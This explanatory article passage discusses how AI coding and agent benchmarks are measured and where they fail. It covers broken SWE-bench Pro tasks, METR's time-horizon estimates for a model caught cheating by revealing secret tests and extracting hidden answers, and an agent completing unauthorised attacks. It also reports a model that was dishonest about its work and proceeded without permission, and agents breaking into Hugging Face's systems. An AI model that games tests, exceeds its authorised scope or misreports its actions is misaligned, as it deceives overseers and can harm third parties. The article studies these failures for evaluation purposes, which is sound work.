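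OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this set too, using an automatic filter that read the tasks, the tests and the agents' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI's researchers, helped by coding agents, judged 200 of these broken (27.4 percent of all the tasks), while teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the earlier advice. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so any broken tasks it missed would raise the figure.

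Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient rather than too strict. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little and would pass incomplete work. If 34.1 percent of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent of the benchmark must be passing some broken tasks, amounting to at least 14 percent of the benchmark. This also suggests that some tests are too lenient, though lucky guesses or memorized solutions could explain it too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

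Stricter tests would have caught some of the changes METR's maintainers turned down, but they would also have rejected more correct solutions that used a different name.

### Three time horizons for one agent

METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. People do each task first, and METR uses the time they take as a measure of its difficulty. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The agent itself may take much less time to do the task.

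Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of each of four lengths, with these invented results:

| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheating attempts | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 64 hours | 0 | 9 | 1 |

If cheating counts as failure, the agent succeeds on 70 percent of four-hour tasks and 30 percent of 16-hour tasks, which puts its 50 percent horizon at eight hours, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. If we discard the cheating attempts, it succeeds in three of the six remaining attempts at 16-hour tasks, so the horizon is 16 hours, and the only evidence about longer tasks is a single failure. If cheating counts as success, the success rate never falls below 70 percent, and any horizon we report is a guess about tasks longer than 64 hours.

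In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when an agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the agent hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

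| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capability. Counting cheats as failures may understate it, since an agent that took a shortcut might have managed without one. Counting them as successes credits the agent for reading the answer, and the resulting 270 hours is far beyond the lengths for which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of that estimate is more than five years of full-time work. All three figures also depend on METR catching the cheats, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions can change how often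 agents cheat.

The usual rule is the most sensible of the three for judging whether the agent does what people ask, because an agent that steals the answer has not done the task. The 11.3-hour estimate would still be too high if some cheats went undetected, and the interval around it is wide. METR instead wanted to judge whether the model might be dangerously capable. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

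### Staying within the limits of a task

A request usually comes with limits, many of them unspoken. Someone who asks an agent to update a website does not expect it to log in with a colleague's password, but tests of the finished website would not detect this. In 2026 developers began to publish separate tests of whether agents stay within their authorised scope, meaning the systems, tools and actions the user has allowed.

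OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol and was better at staying within its authorised scope. It also reports that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information into its written reasoning. If the flags depend partly on that reasoning, some of the apparent improvement may be misbehaviour that went undetected. However, OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitoring mainly when told to try, which is a reason to doubt that undetected misbehaviour explains the whole difference.

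The UK's AI Security Institute obtained results that seem to conflict with OpenAI's. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute tested the models without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that they may have realised the exercise was a simulation. The rate of completed attacks also depends on both willingness and skill. If two models each tried in 40 percent of runs, but one finished three-quarters of its attempts and the other a sixth, their rates would be 30 and 7 percent. Still, skill doesn't explain why Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and went ahead. OpenAI's simulation used everyday programming work, so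 Astra could be better behaved there and worse in a security exercise.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in an interview reprinted in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was worse than its predecessor in both respects, but better at finishing difficult tasks without help.

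Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and what OpenAI calls laziness, where an agent gives up at the first obstacle. An agent that does nothing never exceeds its authority, so a scope test is of little use without a measure of how much work the agent does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' robot similarly earned its best safety scores by missing the bowl. The interview includes no rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI did not yet know the cause and planned to investigate it.

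Scope tests cover only situations their designers have imagined, but real incidents can reveal others. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents' main goal seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing its answers. Such an incident can suggest what to test for next, but estimating how often incidents like it occur also requires counting the comparable runs that ended without one.

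### Work that no test can score

In November 2026, METR extended its measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which need human judges. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design evaluations that METR could use. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

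These results fit the view that training on tasks scored by tests improves that kind of work most. They don't show that the models were pursuing the wrong goal, because a model that tried to design a good evaluation but lacked the judgement would get the same low score. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which agents manage much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest.

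The companies own this kind of data and decide who sees it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR also says readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

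METR had closer access to Anthropic, where it worked with internal data and interviews from August to October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than it would like.
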